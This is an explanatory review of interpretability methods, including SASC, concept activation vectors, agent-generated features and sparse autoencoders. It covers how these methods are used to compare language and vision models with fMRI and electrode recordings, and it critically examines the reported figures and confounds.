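Questions require someone to decide in advance what might matter. The opposite approach starts with a voxel and searches for a description of what it responds to. *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) introduces SASC, short for "summarize and score", which automates this search. SASC is designed for any function that turns text into a single number, such as a unit in a language model or an encoding model fitted to one voxel.

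SASC first runs a large collection of three-word phrases through the function and keeps those with the highest outputs. A language model, GPT-3 in this study, then proposes five descriptions from a sample of these phrases. For one voxel, the top phrases included "sliced cucumber", "cut the apples" and "sauteed shiitake", and the resulting description was "food preparation".

GPT-3 then writes ten sentences that fit each description and ten that do not, and SASC compares the function's outputs:

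$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{mean}\, f(\text{Text}^+) - \text{mean}\, f(\text{Text}^-)}{\sigma_f}$$

Here $\text{Text}^+$ is the set of sentences that fit, $\text{Text}^-$ is the set of those that do not, and $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the function's output over the original collection of phrases. If sentences about cooking gave an average output of 0.9, the other sentences averaged 0.1, and the standard deviation was 0.5, the score would be 1.6. SASC keeps the description with the highest score.

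To test SASC, the researchers built 54 functions, each with a known preference, such as text about mathematics. SASC recovered the right description for 88% of them, and for 75% without the scoring step. Accuracy fell to about two-thirds when the phrases came from an unrelated collection or when the researchers added noise. Some of the wrong descriptions were too vague, such as "language" for a function that preferred ungrammatical text.

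The team then described 1,500 voxels that their encoding models predicted well. The average score was 1.27, which is probably somewhat too high because SASC picks the highest-scoring of five candidates and reports its score on the same sentences used to pick it. The voxel descriptions mentioned relationships, family and physical action more often than descriptions of BERT features did. This could reflect a difference between brains and language models, or a difference in the material, since the voxel models came from podcast stories and the BERT features from Wikipedia.

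The function $f$ is a regression on the activations of a LLaMA model, so a high score shows that "food preparation" describes the encoding model's output. The procedure does not measure brain responses to the test sentences. Singh, Hsu and colleagues report some evidence that the descriptions also fit brain responses that the models had not seen, but they present the descriptions as hypotheses for later experiments, in which people would hear new text written to fit each one. The method also covers only a voxel's strongest responses, and short phrases cannot reveal a preference that depends on the plot of a story.

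### Concepts as directions

With images, it is often easier to define a concept by examples than by a question. A concept activation vector is a direction in a layer's activations that separates examples of a concept from other inputs. According to *FastCAV* (2025), Kim and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 by training a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart and taking the direction perpendicular to its boundary. *ConEx* (2026) uses a simpler calculation, the difference between the average activations:

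$$v_C = \text{mean}(\text{concept examples}) - \text{mean}(\text{other examples})$$

In a layer with two units, pictures of striped objects might produce average activations of (3, 1) and other pictures (1, 1). The vector for "striped" is the difference, (2, 0). To test whether the network uses stripes to recognise zebras, researchers calculate how the zebra score changes when the activations move slightly in this direction. If the score's gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the result is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × (−0.2) = 1. This is positive, so moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score. Researchers repeat the calculation on many zebra pictures to see how consistently the score rises.

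*Concept activation vectors* (2025) explains that the classifier's accuracy indicates how clearly the layer encodes the concept. The direction is less certain. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that it depends on which random pictures serve as the contrast and on chance in training the classifier, so two researchers using the same zebra pictures could get different vectors. Concept relevance propagation, a related method, extends layer-wise relevance propagation to trace how particular concepts contributed to a decision.

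*XAI2Brain* proposes both methods as an interface between a network's representations and human concepts. But no study on arXiv appears to have matched concept activation vectors to brain recordings. *Deep Neural Encoder-Decoder Model to Relate fMRI Brain Activity with Naturalistic Stimuli* (2025) mentions them only as future work. The most similar analysis is in *BrainFLORA* (2025), which represents a category such as food by the embedding of the sentence "This picture is food". It then locates the voxels that contribute most to that category in one person's scans and tests whether a model needs them to reconstruct the category. The direction for each category therefore comes from a text encoder rather than a set of examples.

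The missing study looks feasible, because neuroscientists already locate the brain's language network by taking a similar difference of averages. Researchers could measure how far each picture's activations lie along an AI model's "striped" direction, then test whether those values predict any voxel's response to the same pictures.

### Who thinks of the names?

When people can read a feature, they can catch mistakes that they would miss by looking only at a good score. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote features as computer code, without training a network. A fixed program fitted the usual regression to brain data and returned a score, and the agent revised its code hundreds of times. For one participant from the same story recordings that Benara and colleagues used,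 the score rose slowly and then jumped from 0.067 to 0.104 in a single step, well above GPT-2 XL's score of 0.079.

The features behind the jump encode only how far into the story each word came. On their own they scored about 0.090. The signal in these scans starts unusually high and ends unusually low, whatever the story is about, so a feature that tracks position can predict it without using language. Mehta and colleagues recommend trimming about 80 seconds from the edges of each scan. Earlier work found that a similar drift inflated the scores of models with long contexts by up to 20%. The ten-word questions carry little information about position, so they should be much less affected.

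The same approach gives an independent check on the speech result. In a patient whom doctors recorded for a week, the agent's sound features accounted for about 73% of the variance that Whisper explained. Shimizu and colleagues found a similar share, 79%, with different features and patients.

Naming a feature can still make an explanation seem more certain than the data support. In visual cortex, the agent's program combined 14 kinds of computation, and features that classify shading into shapes such as pits and ridges made up 38% of the prediction in V1. When the researchers removed these features and refitted the regression, the loss was at most 1.5%, because the other features carried nearly the same information. Despite the 38% share, such a small loss gives little support to the claim that V1 responds to surface shape.

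The larger limit is that researchers can only test features that someone, or some language model, thought to name. Experts are not especially good at judging which features matter. Singh, Antonello and colleagues asked researchers to rate the 35 questions, and the ranking from the 12 who replied correlated at only 0.31 with how well each question predicted brain activity. They underrated technical terminology and cultural references. Machines can propose far more candidates, but Mehta and colleagues found that their agent recombined known ideas, such as edge filters from vision textbooks, and did not invent new principles.

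Shimizu and colleagues suggest looking for unnamed features by removing from a model's activations everything that named features can predict, then studying what remains. Another approach is to learn features from the model first and name them afterwards. Lepori and colleagues found that features learned by a sparse autoencoder predicted activity in the brain's language network, recorded while people listened to single sentences, better than either Benara and colleagues' 29 questions or Eng1000.

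## What do sparse features of language models show about language in the brain?

A small set of sparse features can predict the brain's response to a sentence about as well as a language model's full activations. Many of these features are broad, such as whether the sentence describes a place or an emotion. Researchers find sparse features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to reconstruct the model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers don't have to think of the features in advance, as they do with the yes-or-no questions. They still have to work out what each feature means, and the features themselves are more in doubt than how well they predict.

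### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE encodes a vector of activations $x$ as a longer vector of feature strengths $f$, then decodes $f$ into an approximation of the original, $\hat{x}$. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, use the standard equations:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_d) + b_e\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_d$$

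ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or active to some positive degree. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts these directions, the encoder weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offsets $b_d$ and $b_e$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared error penalises a poor reconstruction, and the sum penalises activity, which pushes the SAE to describe each input with few features. $\lambda$ sets the balance between these penalties. Guo and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16,384 features for the 1,600 activations in a layer of GPT-2 XL, with about 50 features active at once. The reconstructions kept at least 95% of the variance in the activations.

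A toy layer with two units can hold three features, "place", "emotion" and "number", in directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A word with a "place" strength of 2 produces activations of (2, 0). An encoder that uses the same three directions, with no offsets, computes 2, −1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 2, 0 and 0. The decoder restores (2, 0) exactly. If "place" and "emotion" are both active at strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the encoder outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0. It detects the right features, but at half their true strength, because the two features interfere with each other.

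Features interfere less when fewer are active at once. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) uses compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing a sparse signal from few measurements, to argue that sparse coding can recover the original features, though not their order. But nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers evaluate an SAE by measuring how interpretable its features are. In the early study *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, SAE features scored higher on automated tests of interpretability than directions found by other methods.

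### Why the original weights are hard to read

An ordinary encoding model gives each voxel a weight for every activation, but superposition makes those weights ambiguous. Zeng and Gallant (2025), in *Disentangling Superpositions*, point out that different combinations of meanings can produce identical predicted brain activity. In the toy layer, suppose only "place" excites voxel A, while "emotion" and "number" both suppress voxel B.

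| Feature in the word | Activations | Voxel A | Voxel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Emotion | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | −1 |
| Number | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | −1 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

A regression on the activations gives both voxels the same weights, about (0.67, 0), and only their baselines differ. These weights don't show that voxel A responds more to places while voxel B responds less to emotions and numbers. A regression on the three features does show this, with weights of (1, 0, 0) for voxel A and (0, −1, −1) for voxel B.

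Zeng and Gallant converted word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, into a larger set of sparse, non-negative "concept atoms". In fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, the atoms predicted brain activity as well as conventional dense features did. They also separated the overlapping brain maps for time, space and number.

### Giving a feature a name

SAE features are identified only by number, so researchers usually name one by collecting the passages that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. Lepori and colleagues did this by hand, using Neuronpedia, a public database of features and their top examples. They labelled feature 79 "scenery" because it was most active on text about places, such as a new dog park or a crash into a ditch.

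A feature's top examples can also fail to show what it measures in a particular experiment. Feature 44 is active on the first token of a text. Lepori and colleagues averaged each feature over all the tokens in a sentence, so feature 44 had a higher average in sentences with fewer tokens. Every sentence had the same number of words, but tokenisers split rare words into more tokens than common ones, so in this experiment feature 44 partly measured how common the words were.

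Guo and colleagues had far too many features to label by hand. They showed GPT-4 the 20 tokens that activated each feature most, with some surrounding text, and asked it to choose a category:

- **Semantic:** the tokens share a meaning, such as physical objects.
- **Syntactic:** the tokens share a grammatical role.
- **Lexical:** the tokens share a form, such as the ending "-ment".
- **Prediction:** the feature rises and falls with the model's uncertainty about the next word.
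- **Other:** there is no consistent pattern.

Two graduate students then checked 500 of the labels. The paper reports that they disagreed with GPT-4 on 14% of them, but its table of the 500 labels implies about 21%. Most of the disagreements involved the "other" category. The main results barely changed when the researchers used only the labels GPT-4 was most confident about.

### Eighteen features per voxel

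Lepori and colleagues reanalysed scans of eight people who had each listened to 200 varied sentences three times. The scanner had a 7-tesla magnet, more than twice as strong as the usual 3 tesla. The researchers averaged the three responses to each sentence and used only left-hemisphere voxels that responded reliably. The language model was Gemma 2 2B, whose layers each have 2,304 activations per token.

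Most of the analysis used a Matryoshka SAE, which has the same basic design as a standard one but trains its features in nested sets, like Russian dolls. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features alone, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

Here $m$ takes the values 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. The first 128 features have to approximate every activation vector without the others, so they come to represent common properties. Later features add progressively finer detail.

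Besides the SAE features, the researchers included the average surprisal of each sentence as a predictor, which let them separate how difficult a sentence was to process from what it was about. For each voxel, they started with the 8,000 features that correlated best with its response. They narrowed these down with lasso regression, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so sets most weights to exactly zero. They then fitted a ridge regression using the remaining features and surprisal. They repeated the selection within each set of training sentences, so the test sentences did not influence it.

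The lasso kept an average of 18 Matryoshka features per voxel, and these predicted brain responses about as well as the dense activations. Features from JumpReLU, a common type of SAE without nested sets, did somewhat worse. The Matryoshka features also outperformed Zeng and Gallant's dictionary of 1,000 concept atoms. That dictionary came from word embeddings, which represent a word the same way in every sentence, while the SAE features came from activations that reflect context.

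Lepori and colleagues checked the interpretations against voxels whose preferences earlier work had partly established. Surprisal alone was enough to predict voxels that respond to hard sentences, but predicting voxels that prefer abstract sentences also required content features. The scenery feature had a negative weight in 156 of the 160 abstract voxels, and a feature for emotions and relationships had a positive weight in 144. This agreement is encouraging, but the 160 voxels are not independent confirmations, because the researchers had selected them, 20 per person, for following the same pattern of responses.

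A single voxel's list of features is much less stable than the group's. When the researchers split the sentences into two halves and repeated the selection, the features chosen most often for the group were largely the same. For individual voxels, the overlap between the two lists averaged 0.24 for those that responded more to abstract sentences and 0.19 for those that responded more to concrete ones, where 1 would mean identical lists. When several features carry similar information, lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, and changing a few sentences can change which one it keeps.

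### Difficulty in frontal areas, content in temporal areas

Surprisal alone predicted responses in the frontal parts of the language network relatively well. Adding features of content clearly improved predictions in the temporal parts, but not significantly in the middle frontal gyrus. In two other datasets, one of people reading 1,000 sentences and one of people listening to stories, the gain was again smallest in the middle frontal gyrus, and it was largest in the anterior temporal lobe.

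This fits the idea that frontal language areas respond mainly to how hard a sentence is, while temporal areas also respond to its content. But content and difficulty overlap, so some of the apparent response to content may be a response to difficulty that average surprisal doesn't capture. Feature 44, for example, partly measures how common the words are, and it was one of the two features selected most often across the network, even with surprisal already in the model.

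The regions otherwise drew on much the same features. To test this, Lepori and colleagues took the features selected for one voxel, kept the signs of their weights and used them to predict another voxel. The average score was 0.51 when both voxels were in the same language region and 0.50 when they were in different ones. The difference between people was larger, with a score of 0.61 when both voxels came from the same person and 0.49 when they came from different people. Altogether, 828 features were useful for at least one voxel, though a handful came up repeatedly.

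Kleinman and Goldstein (2026), in *Back to the Feature*, found sharper differences. They recorded from electrodes on the surface of the brain while people listened to a story. With the original activations, the same activations seemed to matter everywhere and at all times. With SAE features and lasso, different sets of features predicted activity in the superior temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus, and different sets predicted activity before and after a word began. They attribute the uniformity in the original activations to polysemantic units, which mix features that matter in different places.

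The two studies need not conflict. Electrodes track activity during a single word, while fMRI gives one response for a whole sentence, and parts of the superior temporal gyrus process sound rather than language. The methods also test different things. Lasso can select different features for two regions even if either set would predict activity in both, so the transfer test is a stricter way to show that regions differ.

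SAEs trained on a language model can only find features that the model represents. *Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features* learns one dictionary from the model and the brain together, using fMRI recordings of people listening to natural speech. It classifies each feature as shared, brain-specific or model-specific by how much the feature helps predict each system. Language about the body, family and action tended to be brain-specific, while colloquial expressions tended to be model-specific. Unlike a brain score, this kind of analysis can reveal what a model lacks.

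### Voxels that respond to people

In Lepori and colleagues' study, some voxels, called "Ghost" voxels, responded reliably to sentences but followed neither of the known patterns, difficulty or concreteness. The sparse features predicted most of these voxels poorly, but 32 of them shared a profile of ten features, including ones for emotions and relationships, for people taking part in events, and for words such as "his" and "our".

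The researchers then searched another 1,490 Ghost voxels from anywhere in the left hemisphere for the same profile. They counted a voxel as aligned if the ten features predicted it well and at least seven had the same sign as in the original group. In the five people with more than three aligned voxels, 143 of the 178 aligned voxels (80%) lay in the left temporoparietal junction, within an area associated with reasoning about what other people think (theory of mind). Of the voxels that the features predicted well but with different signs, only 20 of 86 (23%) lay there.

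Nothing in the method favoured that location, so the concentration is good evidence that the profile picks out something real. It is weaker evidence that these voxels support theory of mind, because the boundaries of the area came from other people's brains and these eight participants did no theory-of-mind task. Three of the eight did not clearly show the pattern. Neighbouring voxels also tend to respond alike, so the 178 voxels amount to far fewer than 178 independent observations. A sentence about a person can differ from one about a landscape in many ways unrelated to minds, which is a reason to test the voxels with new sentences.

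### Which meanings, and where

Guo and colleagues grouped thousands of features by category. Their scans came from eight people who had each listened to 27 stories, about six hours in total. At layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, where the brain match was strongest, semantic features alone reached an average correlation of 0.285, compared with 0.304 for all the SAE features. That is 94% of the full set's correlation, or 88% of its explained variance.

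| Features used to predict the brain | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| All SAE features | 0.304 |
| Semantic | 0.285 |
| Answers to yes-or-no questions | 0.278 |
| Principal components of the activations | 0.251 |
| Random features, as many as the semantic ones | 0.198 |
| Ratings of individual words | 0.194 |
| Syntactic | 0.127 |
| Prediction | 0.087 |
| Lexical | 0.019 |

The semantic features predicted much better than an equal number of random features. This comparison matters because 41% of the features at this layer were semantic, and larger sets tend to predict better. The semantic features did not significantly outperform the yes-or-no questions.

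The categories also suggest that middle layers match the brain best because they contain the most information about meaning. Lexical features made up 55% of the dictionary at the model's input and 5% near its output. Semantic features were most common at layer 24, and prediction features became more common in later layers, reaching 37% at layer 44. The explanation is plausible, though it rests on the share of semantic features and the match to the brain peaking at the same layer.

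For a more specific test, Guo and colleagues divided the semantic features into five topics: concrete things, events, emotions, social and mental life, and places. They used three earlier lines of neuroscience research to predict which of five brain regions each topic would match best, which gave 10 predicted pairs out of a possible 25. They report that seven pairs were significant, including six of the predicted ones. If the seven had been drawn at random from the 25, six or more would have been predicted pairs only about 0.7% of the time.

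The match is probably real but less striking than that figure suggests. The text names eight significant combinations, all of them predicted, which conflicts with the count of seven, six of them predicted. Some regions were also easier to predict than others, whatever the topic. The posterior temporal region had the highest overall semantic score and appeared in three of the ten predictions, while the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex had the lowest and appeared in one. These differences alone would produce some agreement. The earlier research was also not entirely independent of the new test, because Alexander Huth is an author of two of the three sources and of the scan dataset. Even so, ratings of single words for properties such as concreteness and emotion produced only two significant combinations and matched the predictions much less well, so the SAE features seem to add something.

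### A result larger than the total

Guo and colleagues also replaced the semantic features at layer 24 with their average values and measured how much worse the brain prediction became. They report that r² fell by 0.14, but the full model explained only 0.092 of the variance, and r² cannot fall by more than its starting value.

The appendices repeat the figure without resolving the problem. The 0.14 might be a fall in the correlation r instead of r², or it might be an average of r² across voxels. The second is possible because the 0.092 equals the average correlation squared (0.304²), and an average of squares can be larger than the square of an average. The paper does not give enough information to decide, so the 0.14 is best set aside.

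Other analyses in the paper measure nearly the same thing and give more plausible results. Refitting the regression without the semantic features gave a correlation of 0.194. Squared, that is 0.038 of the variance, about 0.055 less than the full model explained. Variance partitioning gave the semantic features a unique share of 0.048, which should equal the 0.055 drop and is close to it. It is reasonable to conclude that slightly more than half of the variance the model explained depended on semantic features and could not be explained by the others, though the exact share is uncertain. The paper also divides the explained variance with Shapley values, the quantity that SHAP estimates. These should add up to 0.092, but the reported values add up to 0.083.

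Even a consistent figure would describe only the regression that predicts brain activity from the model. The paper does not report how removing the semantic features affected GPT-2 XL's own predictions, so it does not show that those predictions depend on the features.

### How much of the model does the match use?

Lepori and colleagues found that the first 128 features of the Matryoshka SAE, 0.4% of the dictionary, predicted activity in the language network better than all the later features combined. They conclude that the match between the language model and the brain depends on the model's most general information and not on its idiosyncratic details.

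Using only 200 sentences limits what the study can show about rare features. The lasso is unlikely to select a feature that is active in only three sentences, even if the brain responds to it. However, the researchers checked that thousands of later features were active in at least one sentence, and some were active in nearly every sentence. The general features also did best in the dataset of stories. But each voxel pools many neurons, so it might respond to broad properties even if the individual neurons respond to narrow ones.

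Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, reached a similar conclusion without an SAE. They used reduced-rank regression, which looks for the smallest set of directions in the activations that can predict all the recordings at once. It starts with an ordinary ridge regression, whose weights $W$ turn the activations $X$ into predictions $\hat{Y} = XW$ for every recording site. It then finds the $k$ patterns across sites, $V_k$, that account for most of the predicted activity, and traces them back to $k$ directions in the activations:

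$$A_k = W V_k$$

The researchers kept only the information along these directions, fitted a new regression and increased $k$ until the predictions were close to their best. Across two sets of electrode recordings and one of fMRI, this took only tens of directions, or 1 to 3% of the model's dimensions. In a podcast dataset, the average was 20.

For comparison, principal component analysis picks the directions along which the model's activations vary most, without using brain data. It typically needed hundreds of directions to predict brain activity as well as this method did. The directions most useful for predicting brain activity are therefore not the ones along which the activations vary most.

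A method with access to the brain data unsurprisingly needs fewer directions than one without it. One direction is always enough for a single voxel, because the voxel's weights define that direction. The number of directions therefore measures how many distinct patterns the model can predict across the recording sites, which depends on the recordings as well as the model. In an earlier analysis of the scans that Lepori and colleagues used, two patterns, difficulty and concreteness, captured most of the predictable response. Paris and Finn leave open whether the small number reflects coarse recordings or information that the language models lack.

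One of the six models was a GPT-2 with random weights, so a compact match does not require a model that has learned language. The reported number of dimensions also excludes groups of sites that the models could hardly predict, with best correlations of 0.005 or less. Including them raised the number by about a thousand for some layers.

The most informative result is that directions found in some participants worked almost as well in a participant whose data was not used to find them, though the gap was larger in a dataset of people watching a film. The directions carried over only partly between datasets. The two electrode datasets emphasised similar properties of language, while the fMRI dataset emphasised different ones. Some of the directions also carried information about how loud the speech was, although the models had read only a transcript. This is the same kind of confound as word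 length in Toneva's work, since loudness correlates with certain words and positions in a sentence.

### Do the two results conflict?

The first 128 Matryoshka features best reconstruct the activations, so they should capture much of the variance. This seems at first to conflict with Paris and Finn's finding that the brain-predictive directions differ from the directions of greatest variance.

But a feature can be general without being one of the largest sources of variance. Suppose a layer has 100 general features, ranked by how much variance each accounts for, and the brain recordings track 15 of them scattered through the ranking. Three analyses would then give different but correct results. A test like Lepori and colleagues' would show that general features account for the match. Reduced-rank regression would need 15 directions. Principal component analysis would need many more, because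 it adds directions in order of variance and would include many irrelevant ones before it had all 15.

This could reconcile the findings, but neither study tested it. The studies used different language models and recordings, and Lepori and colleagues analysed averages over whole sentences while Paris and Finn analysed individual words. A direct test would apply both methods to the same scans and measure how much of the brain-predictive space lies within the space of the first 128 features.

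*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* reports that a layer's intrinsic dimension, a measure of how complex its features are, strongly predicts how well it explains both fMRI and electrode recordings. This is consistent with so few directions being enough, because a layer with richer features may be more likely to contain the few that the recordings reflect. Complexity alone is not enough, though. When Guo and colleagues projected the activations onto random directions, as many as layer 24's effective dimensionality, the correlation was only 0.201, compared with 0.285 for semantic features.

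### Can researchers trust the features?

An SAE's features depend on how researchers train it. Retraining one may produce different individual features, as Hu and colleagues warned. Guo and colleagues trained theirs with three random seeds and found that the scores hardly changed, but they did not report whether the features were the same. We would expect stable scores even if each run divided the same information into different features. A claim that a brain region matches semantic features in general could therefore hold after retraining even if a claim about feature 79 did not.

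Dictionary size also matters because of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature, such as "emotion", with several narrower ones, such as "grief", "anger" and "joy". Whether a voxel seems to track emotion in general or only grief may then depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose. Guo and colleagues tried dictionaries of about 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 features and got semantic scores of 0.268, 0.285 and 0.287. These similar scores again show that the semantic category as a whole is stable.

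Feature absorption is harder to spot. Suppose "animal" and "dog" are two directions at right angles, each active at strength 1 when the text mentions a dog. Representing them with separate features takes 2 units of activity. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activations with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Because training penalises activity, the SAE may learn this combined feature for dogs and leave the "animal" feature inactive whenever a dog appears. A voxel that responds to all animals would then seem to respond to "animals except dogs" plus "dogs". Matryoshka training should reduce this problem, because the earliest features have to reconstruct the activations for text about dogs without using the later ones.

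De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested whether the choice of axes matters. They matched each voxel in the brain's language network to the single language-model unit that correlated best with it, then randomly rotated the model's axes and repeated the matching. Rotation preserves the distances between sentences, so it would make no difference if the original axes were arbitrary. Across 12 models, rotation lowered the average correlation by 17% in one fMRI experiment (from 0.065 to 0.054) and by 27% in another (from 0.071 to 0.052).

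The original units therefore have some meaning of their own, even though superposition mixes features within them. But they did worse than the best rotation de Varda and colleagues could find, so an SAE might do better. The same approach could test an SAE. If its features capture real divisions in how the brain represents language, individual features should match individual voxels better than random mixtures of those features.

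The strongest criticism is that language models may not compute with SAE features at all, since some researchers have found that simple methods control a model's output better than these features do. Lepori and colleagues reply that this does not affect their work, because they "merely require an unsupervised, interpretable feature basis to predict neural responses". This is a fair answer when the goal is to describe what a voxel responds to. A feature that tracks scenery can help show that a voxel responds less to scenery, whether or not Gemma uses that feature to predict the next word.

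The reply also limits what the features can explain. If it does not matter whether the language model uses them, they are just descriptions of the text, like the yes-or-no questions, even though they come from a network. A match between such a feature and a voxel shows that both vary with the same property of a sentence, but it does not show how the model or the brain computes or uses that property.

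The reply fits less well with Lepori and colleagues' other main claim, that the success of the first 128 features points to a deeper correspondence between language models and the brain. That claim is about how the model organises information, so it does depend on whether the SAE's hierarchy comes from the model or from how the researchers trained the SAE. They could test this by removing the general features from Gemma as it runs and checking whether this worsens its predictions more than removing equally active features that do not predict the brain.

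## What do sparse features show about vision in the brain?

Sparse features of an image network predict activity in the visual cortex somewhat better than the network's own activations do. Researchers have also applied sparse methods directly to brain scans and found activity patterns that correspond to things as specific as surfing or kitchens. Much of the interest comes from the idea that superposition can make a network and a brain look less alike than they are. This is easy to show in theory, but the gains in real brain data have been modest.

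Sparse coding was a theory of vision before it was a tool for studying AI. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) recounts how Olshausen and Field used it in the 1990s to explain why simple cells in the visual cortex respond to the patterns they do. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) points out that interpretability researchers reverse the method. The original theory treated neurons as the sparse features and natural images as the data, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) treats the units as the data and has to find the features.

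### The Natural Scenes Dataset

Most of the brain evidence comes from one set of scans, the Natural Scenes Dataset. Eight people each saw 9,000 to 10,000 colour photographs over 30 to 40 sessions in a 7-tesla scanner. Only four completed every session. Each photograph stayed on the screen for three seconds, and participants said whether they had seen it before. They saw most pictures up to three times, so researchers can average the responses to reduce noise. A set of 1,000 pictures was the same for everyone, and the rest were different for each person.

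The photographs come from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with people, animals, food, sport and streets. They are much more natural than the isolated objects used in older experiments. But they often show together things that occur together in life, which makes it harder to tell what a voxel is responding to.

### How superposition can hide a match

Longon and colleagues worked out what happens when two systems represent exactly the same features but mix them differently across their units. Call the features $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ and suppose that each unit outputs a weighted sum of them. Unit $i$ in system A has weights $a_{if}$, and unit $j$ in system B has weights $b_{jf}$. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, and each unit's squared weights add up to 1, the correlation between the two units is

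$$r_{ij} = \sum_f a_{if}\, b_{jf}$$

Products of two different features average to zero, so only the features that both units respond to contribute to the correlation between them. The correlation reaches 1 only if the units mix the features in the same proportions. A one-to-one matching score therefore falls below 1 unless every unit in one system has a counterpart in the other that mixes the features in the same proportions.

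Suppose a unit in system A responds only to fur, while a unit in system B responds equally to fur, wheels and stripes. The squared weights of B's unit must add up to 1, so each weight is $1/\sqrt{3}$. The correlation between the units is $1 \times 1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, and no other single-feature unit could match B's unit better. With an equal mixture of $n$ features, the limit is $1/\sqrt{n}$.

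The score also falls when both systems have the same features but mix them differently. If A's units combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while B's combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, each unit shares only one feature with its best match, and the two correlate at only 0.5.

Longon and colleagues also proved that the score returns to 1 if a method recovers the original features exactly. Exact recovery is possible when few enough features are active at once and the mixing keeps them distinguishable. Real SAEs don't recover features exactly, so the researchers tested them on toy networks whose features were known. The data had 64 features, each active 10% of the time, and the networks had 8, 16 or 32 units to store them. The researchers trained two networks of each size from different random starting weights.

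The copies mixed their shared features differently. For almost every unit, the mixture in its best match from the other copy correlated with its own at less than 0.5. The researchers then trained an SAE on each copy and applied soft matching to the SAE features instead of the units. The score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units but fell for those with 8. It came close to 1 with 32 units, where both copies represented nearly all 64 features. The researchers suspect that the two smallest networks had kept largely different features, so there was less of a match to find.

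SAE features are sparser and more numerous than the units, and this alone might change a matching score. To control for this, Longon and colleagues repeated the comparison using an SAE with the same design but random weights on one side.

They also compared pairs of full-sized image classifiers trained from different starting weights. In ResNet50, a convolutional network, SAE features lowered the score in a middle layer and raised it in a deep one. In a vision transformer, they raised it in both layers, but more in the deeper one. Deep layers probably have more superposition to undo because their features are more specific and therefore sparser. In layers with little superposition, the SAE's errors can outweigh the benefit of undoing it.

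### The gain on human scans

Regression also has this problem when a network has more features than units. In the earlier toy example, it gave a perfect score to a region that blended the network's signals, but that network had as many units as features. When three features share two units, like "place", "emotion" and "number" in the previous section, no weighted sum of the units can isolate any one of them. An SAE often can when few features are active at once, because it is not limited to weighted sums.

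A brain comparison only requires disentangling the network, because the regression can recombine the features to fit each voxel. Longon and colleagues made this comparison for the four people who had completed the Natural Scenes Dataset experiment, using voxels from the higher part of the ventral pathway. In the first participant, replacing the network's activations with SAE features raised the comparison score by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer. The other three participants showed similar patterns.

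The SAEs were trained without any brain data, so the improvement is not a result of fitting them to the scans. It is less certain that superposition explains the improvement, because an SAE also gives the regression many more predictors, which are not simple weighted sums of the originals. The researchers acknowledge that the SAE may have built new representations instead of uncovering existing ones. Even if superposition does obscure a match between the transformer's activations and the visual cortex, a gain of 3.5% suggests that regression on the original activations already captures most of it.

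### Measures that do not pair units

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare relations between stimuli, so it should not matter which unit carries which feature. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that superposition lowers these scores too. Let $G_a$ be a table of how much each pair of features overlaps in system A's units, and $G_b$ the same for system B. With many stimuli and uncorrelated features, both measures come out at approximately

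$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a G_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}}$$

This is the cosine similarity between the two tables. If all the features are at right angles in both systems, the tables are identical and the score is 1. If there are more features than units, some features must overlap, and two systems can easily differ in which ones do. If both systems mix $n$ features into $m$ units at random, the expected score is about $m/(m+n)$. Two systems that each store the same 1,000 features in 100 units in this way would score only about 0.09.

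The effect can even reverse a ranking. In simulations, two systems that shared only some features could score higher than two that shared all of them, if the fully matching pair packed its features into fewer units. A table of brain scores could therefore rank one network first even though another shares more features with the brain.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on two families of trained image networks, DINO and CLIP, rather than on brain data. In most comparisons, SAE features from one network predicted the other's activations better than the original activations did. This is weaker support than it looks, because they trained the SAEs in pairs, partly to reconstruct each network's activations from the other's features. Features trained this way should predict the other network well whether or not the networks use superposition.

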